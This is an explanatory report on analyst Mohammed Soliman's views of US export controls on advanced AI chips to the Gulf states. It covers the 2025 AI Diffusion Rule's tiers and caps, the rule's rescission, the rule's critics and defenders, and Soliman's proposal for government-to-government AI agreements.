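# Mohammed Soliman on the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf's access to US AI chips

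## Who is Mohammed Soliman, and which US rules limited the Gulf's access to AI chips?

Mohammed Soliman is a Washington analyst who argues that the United States should sell advanced AI chips to the Arab Gulf states in large numbers and use a formal agreement to tie the region's data centres to American technology. He thinks the US has only a few years to do this before Chinese manufacturers can supply comparable hardware at scale. He was responding to US rules dating from 2023 to 2025. The most far-reaching was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for the chips that train and run large AI models.

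### Career and interests

Soliman is a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, where he works on technology, geopolitics and business in the Middle East and other emerging markets. He comes from Cairo and began his career as an engineer. According to his Middle East Institute profile, he also holds posts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute and Third Way, and Polity Press published his book *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East* in January 2026. He argues his case on chips at length in *From Crude to Compute* (2025), a report on how the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) could link their data centres, power grids and regulations into a shared system.

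He is also a director at McLarty Associates, a global advisory firm. AGSI's *Mohammed Soliman*, a biography from the Arab Gulf States Institute, says he advises investors and companies on technology, AI, finance and energy. McLarty Associates' *Mohammed Soliman*, an older profile from his time as the firm's manager for the Middle East and North Africa, says he helped clients assess markets, plan market entry and find investment opportunities. He therefore writes about policy in a field where he also advises businesses, and journalists have quoted him in both roles.

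The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, supported the December 2025 report. In a notice in the report, the Middle East Institute acknowledges that support, asserts its own intellectual independence and attributes the views to Soliman alone.

### The licence rules of 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes American export controls and grants export licences, which permit shipment of a controlled item to a given buyer or country. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended the controls to the Gulf the following year.

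The US government began by privately instructing companies. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing that the government had told it to obtain licences before selling some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers outside China, including customers in some Middle Eastern countries, which it did not name. Reuters reported that Nvidia's competitor AMD had received a similar letter.

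In October 2023 BIS turned this into a general rule, which took effect on 17 November. US export regulations already sorted countries into groups according to the risk they present. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The new rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country in these three groups, apart from a few that also appear on lists of favoured partners. All six Gulf states were in D:4, so chips going to them needed a licence. The UAE remained in that group until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). The rule reached beyond China to prevent barred users from getting chips, or remote access to them, through third countries.

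Getting a licence for every order is slow when a data centre needs tens of thousands of chips. In October 2024 BIS offered an alternative by extending its validated end-user programme to data centres. A validated end-user is a company that BIS approves in advance, after checking its security and ownership, so suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each order. The programme had previously covered only China and India.

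Similar terms had already been tried in two commercial deals in the Gulf. One was between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, and the other was between Google and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In an interview for *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025), published by the Gulf business outlet AGBI, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described the later rule as a general framework based on the Microsoft–G42 deal.

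### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued that rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security standards for data centres.

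The rule replaced the 2023 list of countries with a licence requirement for the whole world, and then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries:

- Tier 1 consisted of 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies both located and headquartered there could buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would respect the rule's limits on resale and use.
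- Tier 2 was most of the world, including all six Gulf states. BIS would presume in favour of a licence until the country reached a cap, and would refuse licences after that.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, where BIS would presume against a licence.

Headquarters counted as well as location. An Emirati company could not claim Tier 1 treatment by building its data centre in London.

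BIS set the caps in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The table gives the rule's limits and their equivalents in H100s. The limits come from the rule's text as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies.

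| Route for chips into a Gulf state | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, default country cap | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after a government agreement | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| National validated end-user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
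| Universal validated end-user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same 50,000 and 100,000 figures for the country caps. The default cap limited the total that BIS would license to a country over the three years from the start of 2025, and chips delivered before then did not count toward it. BIS set no figures for later years and planned to review the allocations annually.

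The small-order exemption was meant for buyers such as universities, hospitals and research institutes. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so these orders did not reduce what remained for other buyers there.

A government could as much as double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances. The White House described these as arrangements that would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty at publication.

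The two validated end-user routes mattered more for very large projects. The universal version was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or a Tier 1 country, which in practice meant the big American cloud providers. One approval let a company build in many countries, but it could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. A US firm with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 of them in the UAE, more than the UAE's entire default cap.

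National validated end-user status was the version open to Gulf companies such as G42. Each authorization covered one country, and its chip allowance grew every quarter until the start of 2027. Under the rule's guidelines, a company from a Tier 2 country could qualify only if its government already had an arrangement with the United States. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips belonging to either kind of validated end-user would not count against the host country's cap.

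Both routes required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified US government data. Operators could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. They had to send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year, and national validated end-users also had to provide customer lists. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

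The rule also restricted how Gulf data centres could use their chips. Without special authorisation, validated end-users could not train the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, in a Tier 2 country. They could run finished models for customers and do a limited amount of further training. The Gulf could have become a large supplier of AI services under these terms, but the leading American models would still have been trained in the United States and Tier 1 countries.

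Soliman mostly analyzed the rule in his comments to Pasquali, published the day after it appeared, and objected to it more fully later. In those first comments, he said he thought the rule was meant to protect American supremacy in AI computing and keep China behind. He considered it unclear whether Washington would fully enforce its restrictions on Western chipmaking equipment for China and how hard the industry would fight the rule.

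### What the default cap would have filled

The size of the default cap is easier to judge in megawatts, the unit in which developers usually describe data centres. Suppose that a Gulf state had used all of its 790 million TPP on H100s:

1. At about 15,800 TPP each, the cap allows roughly 50,000 chips.
2. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.
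3. Cooling and electrical losses might add 30%, a reasonable guess for a modern site in a hot climate, which brings the figure to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip.
4. Fifty thousand chips at 1.7 kilowatts each need about 85 megawatts.

That is a substantial data centre, but it is small compared with the Gulf's plans. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which Soliman attributes to President Trump's May 2025 visit, has a target capacity of 5 gigawatts. The chips allowed under the default cap would have used less than 2% of that capacity, and those allowed under the doubled cap less than 4%.

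The cap looks even tighter with newer chips, which would deliver the same total computing power with less electricity. A chip of Nvidia's GB200 generation scores about 40,000 TPP, so the cap would have allowed around 20,000 of them. At roughly 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72, plus the same 30%, they would need less than 50 megawatts.

A Gulf state could have hosted more than 85 megawatts under the rule. A single national validated end-user could have reached about 320,000 H100s by 2027, or some 540 megawatts on the same assumptions, and American cloud companies could have added their own 7% shares. The default cap was the binding limit only for a country that had no government agreement with Washington and no validated end-user behind its projects.

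### The rescission of May 2025

The tiers and caps never came into use. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to an alert published that week by the law firm O'Melveny, *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025), BIS cited industry concerns that the restrictions were suppressing innovation, closing off markets and hampering diplomacy, including in the Middle East. BIS promised a replacement rule.

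The 2023 requirement remained in force, and an O'Melveny alert noted that exporters still needed US government approval to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But an earlier paragraph of the alert listed both countries among those that exporters could supply "without needing to submit to additional license reviews". The two statements are consistent only if "additional" means the reviews that the Diffusion Rule would have added.

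Part of the confusion arose because BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule by press release, which could not restore the 2023 wording that the rule had overwritten in the regulations. For the next eighteen months, the published text still required a licence worldwide and still contained the country caps, but BIS enforced a narrower requirement. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that it had applied the licence requirement to destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the usual exceptions for favoured partners, and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operated. The Gulf therefore faced the same requirement as in November 2023.

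In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled on the press release. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case. BIS settled the matter on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries in the text.

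The May 2025 announcement therefore removed the numerical cap, but buyers in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi still needed a US license. It also removed the published formula for how many chips they could expect and on what conditions. The US government now decided the amounts case by case, as it did for G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain in November 2025. BIS did not exempt the UAE government and a list of approved companies there from the license requirement until July 2026.

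## Why did Soliman object to the controls?

In October 2023, Soliman worried mainly that Washington was not explaining its chip controls to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. By May 2025, he wanted it to scrap the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule because he no longer believed the United States could count on remaining the only serious supplier of advanced AI chips.

### October 2023: a warning about diplomacy

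Soliman (2023) wrote *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* in response to the licence requirements that the US government had privately imposed on Nvidia and AMD that summer. Third Way, a Washington think tank where he was then a visiting fellow, published the essay on 11 October, a few days before BIS issued its general rule.

Soliman was concerned that the new requirements could set back the government-led AI programmes in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE had invested large sums. He did not dispute the purpose of the controls. The US government wanted to keep Chinese and Russian companies and government bodies from using AI chips for work with military value, such as analysing satellite images, and to close gaps through which they might still get the chips. The Commerce Department had denied imposing a complete ban on sales to the Middle East but, according to Soliman, would neither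 confirm nor deny that it was cutting off Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Soliman thought this silence was risky. If Washington tightened the controls without explaining itself at length to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, it could appear to be deliberately holding back their economic growth. Gulf leaders might seek a partial technological decoupling from the United States if they came to believe that American officials meant to deny them advanced chips in the long run. He did not say what that would involve, though he noted that Saudi Arabia and the UAE already had extensive economic and technological ties with China.

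He also gave reasons to expect the relationship to survive. The United States was the Gulf's main security provider, had just signed a security agreement with Bahrain and was discussing one with Saudi Arabia. Both sides were used to disagreeing, for example over oil production and Gulf interest in the BRICS group of emerging economies. He called for careful diplomacy but did not ask Washington to lift the licence requirement.

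### January 2025: two doubts about the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule went much further than the 2023 controls, but Soliman at first neither endorsed nor condemned it. He told Pasquali that an idea once "confined to policy papers" had become real and had financial, technological, security and geopolitical consequences.

Soliman raised two doubts about whether the rule could work. The first concerned enforcement of the controls on chipmaking equipment for China. A cap on American chips constrains a country only if it cannot get comparable chips elsewhere, and if Chinese factories could get the equipment, they could eventually supply the countries subject to the cap. The second concerned industry resistance. He said the rule's effect on companies' access to world markets "could be devastating". Four months later, both doubts had become arguments against the rule.

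### May 2025: the case against the tiers

In *Realigning US-Saudi relations for the AI era*, Soliman (2025) rejected the tiers outright. The Middle East Institute published the essay on 5 May, eight days before BIS announced the rescission. Most of it is about Saudi Arabia's suitability as a technology partner, and the case against the rule comes near the end.

Soliman's first objection was to the idea behind the rule. He thought the Biden administration was treating compute as a strategic commodity, with Washington deciding which countries got it and how much. This fairly described the country caps.

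Soliman then argued that the system increasingly penalised American partners. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Israel and India were all in Tier 2, and he thought a choice between two tiers left too little room to judge how far Washington trusted a particular government or how well that government could protect the technology. The restrictions also came as Saudi Arabia was planning to add 42 data centres to the 33 it already had. By his figures, the new sites would add about 2.2 gigawatts, nearly seven times the existing capacity. Chips bought under the default country cap would have used less than 4% of the added capacity, although many of the new sites would presumably also hold ordinary servers.

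Soliman's summary of the rule mentioned the caps and case-by-case licensing but left out the government agreements and validated end-user approvals that could have raised Saudi Arabia's total far above the default cap. His essay therefore makes a stronger case against the ranking of partners and the conditions attached to it than against the limits on how many chips the Gulf could have received.

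Soliman also wrote that the rule rested on the "flawed assumption that America's monopoly over compute is a given". He thought its designers expected China to advance slowly and predictably because the United States and its allies controlled key points in the supply chain. As evidence against this, he cited Huawei, which was preparing to test a new AI processor that used advanced packaging, a way of joining several components so that they perform like one larger chip. He concluded that controls on chip design, manufacturing and exports would not slow China's AI progress much.

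This evidence was weak because Soliman himself described the processor as in early development, and a promising design is little indication of how many working chips a company can make or spare for foreign customers. Huawei's progress was a reason to doubt that the American lead would last, but it did not show that Gulf buyers already had an alternative to US chips.

Finally, he argued that the rule would make American companies lose market share and profits to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, which were offering complete AI systems across the developing world without the safeguards Washington wanted. The United States would then lose influence over how other countries built their AI infrastructure.

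Soliman's reasoning had changed since 2023, along with his tone. In the Third Way essay, he argued that the Gulf might turn away from the United States because it felt mistreated, and that better communication could prevent this. By the May essay, he saw Chinese companies becoming an alternative, so he thought an explanation from Washington would no longer be enough.

### Objections from the Gulf and from American companies

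The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described many Tier 2 states as "furious", particularly the Gulf powers with close economic and military ties to Washington. But public criticism of the rule from named Gulf officials is hard to find, and the clearest objections came from commentators and institutions in the region.

Adrian Monck, a senior adviser at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the rule in *America's AI controls risk stalling the Gulf's billion-dollar vision* (2025), an Arab News column published the week of the rule's release. He called the cap arbitrary and said that making the region's technological sovereignty subject to a quota seemed "almost designed to alienate friends". He argued that the Gulf had shown a clear preference for American technology through its deals with Google and the chip company Groq.

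Monck put existing data centre capacity at 235 megawatts in the UAE and 123 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Even under the default cap, either country could have added about 85 megawatts of H100s, a substantial increase.

Monck differed from Soliman on how much the chips mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that approached Western performance with, he wrote, a tenth of the computing resources. Monck took this as a sign that clever algorithms might count for more than hardware, in which case the Gulf's universities and researchers would become more important. If he was right, the cap was insulting but not very damaging. Soliman's case, by contrast, depends on the view that computing power is scarce and that the countries controlling it will have lasting influence.

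*AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, published by Rasanah, a research institute in Riyadh, makes a more general criticism. It treats controls on AI chips as part of a shift towards "technological protectionism" by both Washington and Beijing, which leaves Gulf states with partners on each side trying to develop their own AI capabilities amid the dispute.

American companies made the commercial argument before Soliman did. Halligan (2025), in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*, reported a February blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries feared a shortage of American AI technology and would look for other suppliers, so the rule would "become a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese equipment makers had expanded rapidly a decade earlier.

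Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it was spending $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, and the rule would have limited how much of its computing power it could place in any one Tier 2 country. The 5G comparison also has a weakness. Chinese companies won those contracts because they could deliver the equipment in quantity, and Smith's warning held only if they could do the same with AI chips.

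On the day the rule was released, Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". A source at the company told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that countries such as the UAE would find it harder to build capacity for ordinary uses such as health care and scientific research. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington technology policy group, objected that the US government was pressing countries to choose between the United States and China. He thought this could alienate partners and strengthen China's position.

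### How officials defended the rule

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who oversaw BIS, answered some of these criticisms the day after the rule came out. According to The National, he said the semiconductor controls were meant to make it harder for China to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. AI could improve command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare.

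An interviewer asked Estevez whether the rule would push China to replace American technology faster. He replied that Beijing had set out to replace it before the controls existed. "There's nothing we're doing that's expediting that path," he said, adding that the controls were making it more difficult.

Soliman said that the controls could not stop Huawei's progress, and that customers under American limits would eventually buy what Huawei produced. He did not blame the controls for that progress, so Estevez's reply does not quite address his claim. The reply is still relevant, because the slower China's progress, the longer those customers would have to wait.

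Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, made that point more directly at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April 2025 (Combs, 2025, *Former White House adviser praises Middle East's 'AI conviction'*). He did not discuss the Diffusion Rule by name, but he defended the strategy behind it. He said DeepSeek had become efficient partly because export controls had left it short of chips, and that it was still "incredibly compute constrained". He wanted the United States to "double down" on its advantage in computing power. He also shared Soliman's broader aim, and described the task as structuring a partnership that would keep the Middle East with the United States.

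The best defence of the rule combines these points with its exemptions. A Gulf government or company could get far more chips than the default cap allowed by accepting American security conditions. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the market in the most powerful AI systems. As long as no other country could supply comparable chips in quantity, the Gulf had good reason to accept those terms. On this view, the limits gave Washington bargaining power, which it would have reduced by removing them early.

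Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Pasquali that American officials saw the conditions as responsible practice for any country that wanted to use American AI technology, while others could see them as a way to extract geopolitical concessions. Soliman's complaint that the controls penalised partners fits the second view, but his prediction that the policy would fail depends on China being able to offer the Gulf a real alternative.

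### Could China have filled the gap?

Soliman's later work casts doubt on this. In his December 2025 report, he wrote that China could not yet make advanced AI chips and deploy them abroad in the quantities needed for gigawatt-scale data centres. He judged Huawei's Ascend 910C to be one generation, or two to three years, behind the best American products. For the time being, only the United States could support projects of that size in the Gulf. In May he had told the United States not to take its monopoly for granted, but it still had much of that monopoly for the largest sites.

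The report gives two examples of Chinese expansion, both weakly supported. Soliman wrote that Huawei had opened an AI data centre in Riyadh in September 2023, but the Reuters article he cited calls it a cloud data centre, which need not contain advanced AI chips. He also quoted Malaysia's national news agency as saying the country had become the first outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend AI servers at national level. But Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reported the following September that Malaysia was still considering Huawei chips for its $494 million national AI project.

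Huawei approached potential customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia about buying its older Ascend 910B AI chips, according to a July 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It was offering a few thousand chips at most, while the two countries had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same report, added that nobody had finalised a deal and that parties in the UAE had shown no interest.

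In *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, Stan (2026) wrote in late August that Huawei had still not completed a deal to sell Ascend chips abroad after more than a year of trying. She attributed its low production to American restrictions on chipmaking tools, whose enforcement Soliman had questioned in January 2025. This supports Estevez's claim that the restrictions were slowing China down. By then, Huawei had no confirmed sale of Ascend chips to the Gulf, while American systems were already running there. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) announced the same month that AMD equipment was serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia.

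Huawei's bid in Egypt indicates what it could offer. It proposed 2,008 chips, most from its top Ascend 950 series, and Stan estimated that together they would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimated that a gigawatt of capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. By that estimate, the chips offered to Egypt would have supplied about a thousandth of a gigawatt.

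Even so, the State Department responded quickly to the bid, starting to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre based on Nvidia technology, according to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. A small Chinese offer can therefore help a buyer get better terms from Washington, even if China could not meet the buyer's full needs.

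These events are an imperfect test of Soliman's prediction because BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule before its caps took effect, and Gulf buyers could then expect large American deliveries. They might have taken Huawei's offer more seriously if Washington had held them to the default cap. But even then, the few thousand older chips on offer would have made little difference to their plans.

China was much stronger in other parts of the AI stack. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) described a Chinese presence, built up over nearly a decade, in the region's telecoms networks and data centres, and the growing appeal of cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Lee reported dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. Many involved surveillance or smart-city projects, and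 the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime.

The ties were still growing in September 2026. Warner's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) described Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories arriving in the kingdom. Al-Monitor published *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) alongside a report that Saudi Arabia had chosen the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic AI model. More American chips would not necessarily displace this business, because Chinese models can run on them. Combs noted that Nvidia has said DeepSeek's R1 model works very well on its systems.

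Soliman argues that the shortage of Chinese chips will not last. In the December report, he called it a "critical window" for the United States "to lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem" and warned that Beijing might close the gap in a few years. If China could apply its manufacturing strength to advanced chips, he argued, it could flood the world with cheap products that were "good enough" for most buyers. In March, Soliman (2026) added in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf states could still pursue their ambitions through Beijing, although the route would be longer and more complex.

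Huawei's offers give this some support. In 2025 it was trying to sell the Gulf an older chip because it could not make enough of the 910C. By August 2026 it was offering Egypt a model more advanced than the 910C, though the quantity was still about 2,000 chips. Soliman's claim in March that China's AI stack was gaining ground through "sheer chip volume" and "aggressive global deployment" does not fit Huawei's export record up to that point.

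A temporary lead can also support either side's policy. Soliman would use it to sell quickly, so that Gulf data centres are built around American chips, software and security standards before a rival is ready. A defender of the rule could reply that Washington should demand its strictest conditions while buyers have no other supplier. Selling early also gives less lasting protection if customers have to choose again every few years, and Soliman noted in January 2026 that advanced chips have only a short period at peak performance before newer hardware appears. His case for speed therefore depends on software, standards and legal commitments keeping Gulf buyers with American suppliers when they replace their first chips.

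## What did he want instead, and how did he respond to the rescission?

Soliman wanted to replace the three tiers with one worldwide licensing system, in which governments would sign binding agreements with Washington in return for wider access to American chips. He published the idea in May 2025, shortly before BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. He appears not to have commented directly on the rescission in print that month, though he later wrote approvingly about the change in policy. In later work he called for published security requirements, defined delivery times and faster approvals for trusted partners. He did not ask Washington to end all conditions.

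### The exchange he proposed for Saudi Arabia

Soliman briefly proposed a replacement for the rule near the end of his essay on US-Saudi relations. He wanted "a unified global licensing regime anchored in binding, government-to-government AI agreements". Saudi Arabia would sign a comprehensive agreement that could serve as a model for the rest of the Gulf and for developing countries elsewhere.

Saudi Arabia would commit to strong export controls and validated end-user standards. It would also accept "co-governed infrastructure", which presumably means the two countries would share oversight of the data centres. In return, it would get broader access to American AI hardware and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications.

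He left the hardest terms open: how many chips Saudi Arabia would get, whether American officials could inspect the data centres, and what would happen if either side broke the agreement. Access to foundation models could mean using them over the internet or storing copies in Saudi Arabia, and stored copies would be much easier to steal.

Soliman used the 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42 as a precedent. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the companies said security assurances backed the deal, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report on KSL from the week of the rescission. G42 had already begun removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments under American pressure.

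The deal between Microsoft and G42 showed what a Gulf company would give up for American technology, but it was a commercial agreement, and Microsoft, as an investor, had its own reasons to watch how G42 behaved. An agreement with the Saudi state could cover every data centre in the kingdom, but the US government would have to find its own way of checking compliance.

### How it differed from the rule

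The Diffusion Rule drew on the same precedent, according to Winter-Levy and *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Its higher country caps and its approvals for Gulf companies also depended on agreements between governments. The rule Soliman wanted to discard therefore allowed much of what he wanted for Saudi Arabia.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Soliman's proposal |
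|---|---|---|
| Groups of countries | Three tiers, set in advance | No tiers |
| Government agreement | Optional, in return for more chips | The basis of the whole system |
| Number of chips | Caps for countries and companies | Not specified |
| Oversight of data centres | Operators meet US standards and report to BIS | Shared between the two governments |
| Advanced models | Limits on training them in Tier 2 countries | Broader access to foundation models |

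Soliman's system differed from the rule mainly in the role it gave the agreement. Under the rule, Britain needed no agreement, and Saudi Arabia could have bought chips up to the default cap without one. Soliman did not say what a country without an agreement would get under his system. If it got nothing, some countries would have been worse off than under the rule.

Soliman argued that agreements would let Washington weigh how much it trusted a partner and how well the two could govern the technology together. American officials would still rank countries, but they would do so through negotiation. That would suit Saudi Arabia, which has money and energy to offer, better than a poorer country with less to bargain with.

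Separate deals also carry a security risk. The law firm Steptoe warned in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that government-to-government deals could fragment export controls and make it easier to divert chips to China. Smugglers could work through whichever country had the weakest terms. A common template would reduce this risk, but the more closely Washington followed it, the less it could tailor terms to each partner.

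Verification is another difficulty. Elizabeth Dent argues in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026) that diplomatic assurances cannot settle the questions raised by G42's past links to China. She wants independent verification of the company's operations, ownership and partnerships. Soliman's jointly governed infrastructure could allow this if American inspectors had access to sites and customer records. Without such access, his agreements would depend largely on Gulf governments' promises.

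### What he said in May 2025

Soliman spoke to journalists several times in the days around the rescission, mostly about energy and the new Gulf deals. On 13 May, the day of the BIS announcement, *UAE and US working to announce AI and tech partnership* (Combs, 2025) quoted him as saying that "the real bottleneck for AI is energy". He thought this gave Saudi Arabia and the UAE leverage, because they could build data centres quickly and sell computing power to other countries.

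Soliman came closest to commenting on the rescission after the United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement on 15 May. "This shift enables (the UAE) to deepen its technology partnership with the U.S.", he said in the Reuters report carried by KSL, "while still preserving trade ties with China". He was referring to the easing of restrictions on the UAE, of which the rescission was one part. He expected the Emiratis to follow American standards in computing, cloud services and chip supply chains without abandoning China.

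Soliman returned to the subject of energy in an Indian Express column on 21 May. He argued that American strategy focused on semiconductor export controls and overlooked the energy needed to stay ahead in AI, according to a summary by the Indian exam-preparation company Vision IAS, *Energy, not chips, will determine AI supremacy* (2025). The summary does not mention the rescission, although BIS had announced it eight days before the column. Soliman also discussed export control policy in a podcast recorded on 19 May, the Middle East Institute's *AI, Tech, and the Future of US-Gulf Relations* (2025).

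Soliman's emphasis on energy is in some tension with his case against the chip controls. If electricity is the main constraint on AI worldwide, the Gulf has a strong bargaining position. But a Gulf state with spare electricity still needs chips, and in 2025 it needed American permission to get the best ones. He acknowledged this in his December report, writing that the Gulf's share of new AI computing power "ultimately depends on chip-export approvals".

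The Trump administration's reasons for changing course resembled Soliman's. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said in Riyadh that the Biden-era controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", KSL reported. The administration also argued that blanket restrictions could push allies towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had made the same argument in February, so the resemblance is little evidence that Soliman influenced the decision.

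### "Strategic diffusion" and trusted allies

By December 2025, Soliman was describing the rescission as part of a wider change. He wrote that US policy had moved "away from containment to strategic diffusion", meaning the rapid spread of American technology so that other countries would build their own systems on it. In his primer, posted by the Middle East Institute on 26 February 2026, he called Trump's May 2025 visit to the Gulf "a real pivot" in relations, but he described the easing of chip controls as "prospective" and thought the computing partnership might take years to mature.

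"Containment" is an imprecise description of how the Diffusion Rule treated the Gulf, since companies that met the rule's conditions could have bought large numbers of chips. The policy after the rescission was also less open than "strategic diffusion" suggests, because the 2023 licence requirement still applied.

In the primer, Soliman said the United States and the Gulf were building their relationship on common technical standards, coordinated safeguards and jointly developed infrastructure. This resembles the exchange he had proposed for Saudi Arabia. He called the result "compute-for-alignment", in which Gulf states would choose American technology and the United States would gain a larger AI network without necessarily taking on new military commitments.

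In the December report, Soliman mainly urged Washington to designate all six Gulf states "trusted AI allies". He wanted them to have a fast, predictable route to chips, and wrote that building advanced computing capacity there "should not be encumbered by stringent approval processes". He also called for a formal AI compact or framework agreement between the United States and the Gulf Cooperation Council.

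This changed his earlier proposal in two ways. A list of trusted allies with faster approvals is a kind of tier, and in May he had objected to "rigid hierarchies of trust". Treating the six states as a group also fits poorly with his description of them as "not a monolith". He wrote that they differed widely in their readiness for AI, with the UAE ahead and several others still deciding how much to invest.

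Soliman wanted a faster track for trusted allies at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments in American companies for security risks. This track would clear some categories of investment in advance, including data centres and semiconductor plants. Gulf investors in the United States would have to meet conditions on end-users, on-site staff, the physical location of assets and the choice of technology partners. For chip exports, he wrote of appropriate safeguards but gave no comparable list.

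### The November 2025 approvals

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Soliman called the quantity "modest" in his January 2026 memo, but thought the decision created a legal mechanism for much larger sales.

Each company's 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts at Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives a figure of a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Soliman's estimate implies 2 kilowatts per chip and the other about 2.9, probably because they allow different amounts for cooling and other equipment. The power and cooling assumptions used for the GB200 above give about 82 megawatts. All three figures are 2% or less of the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

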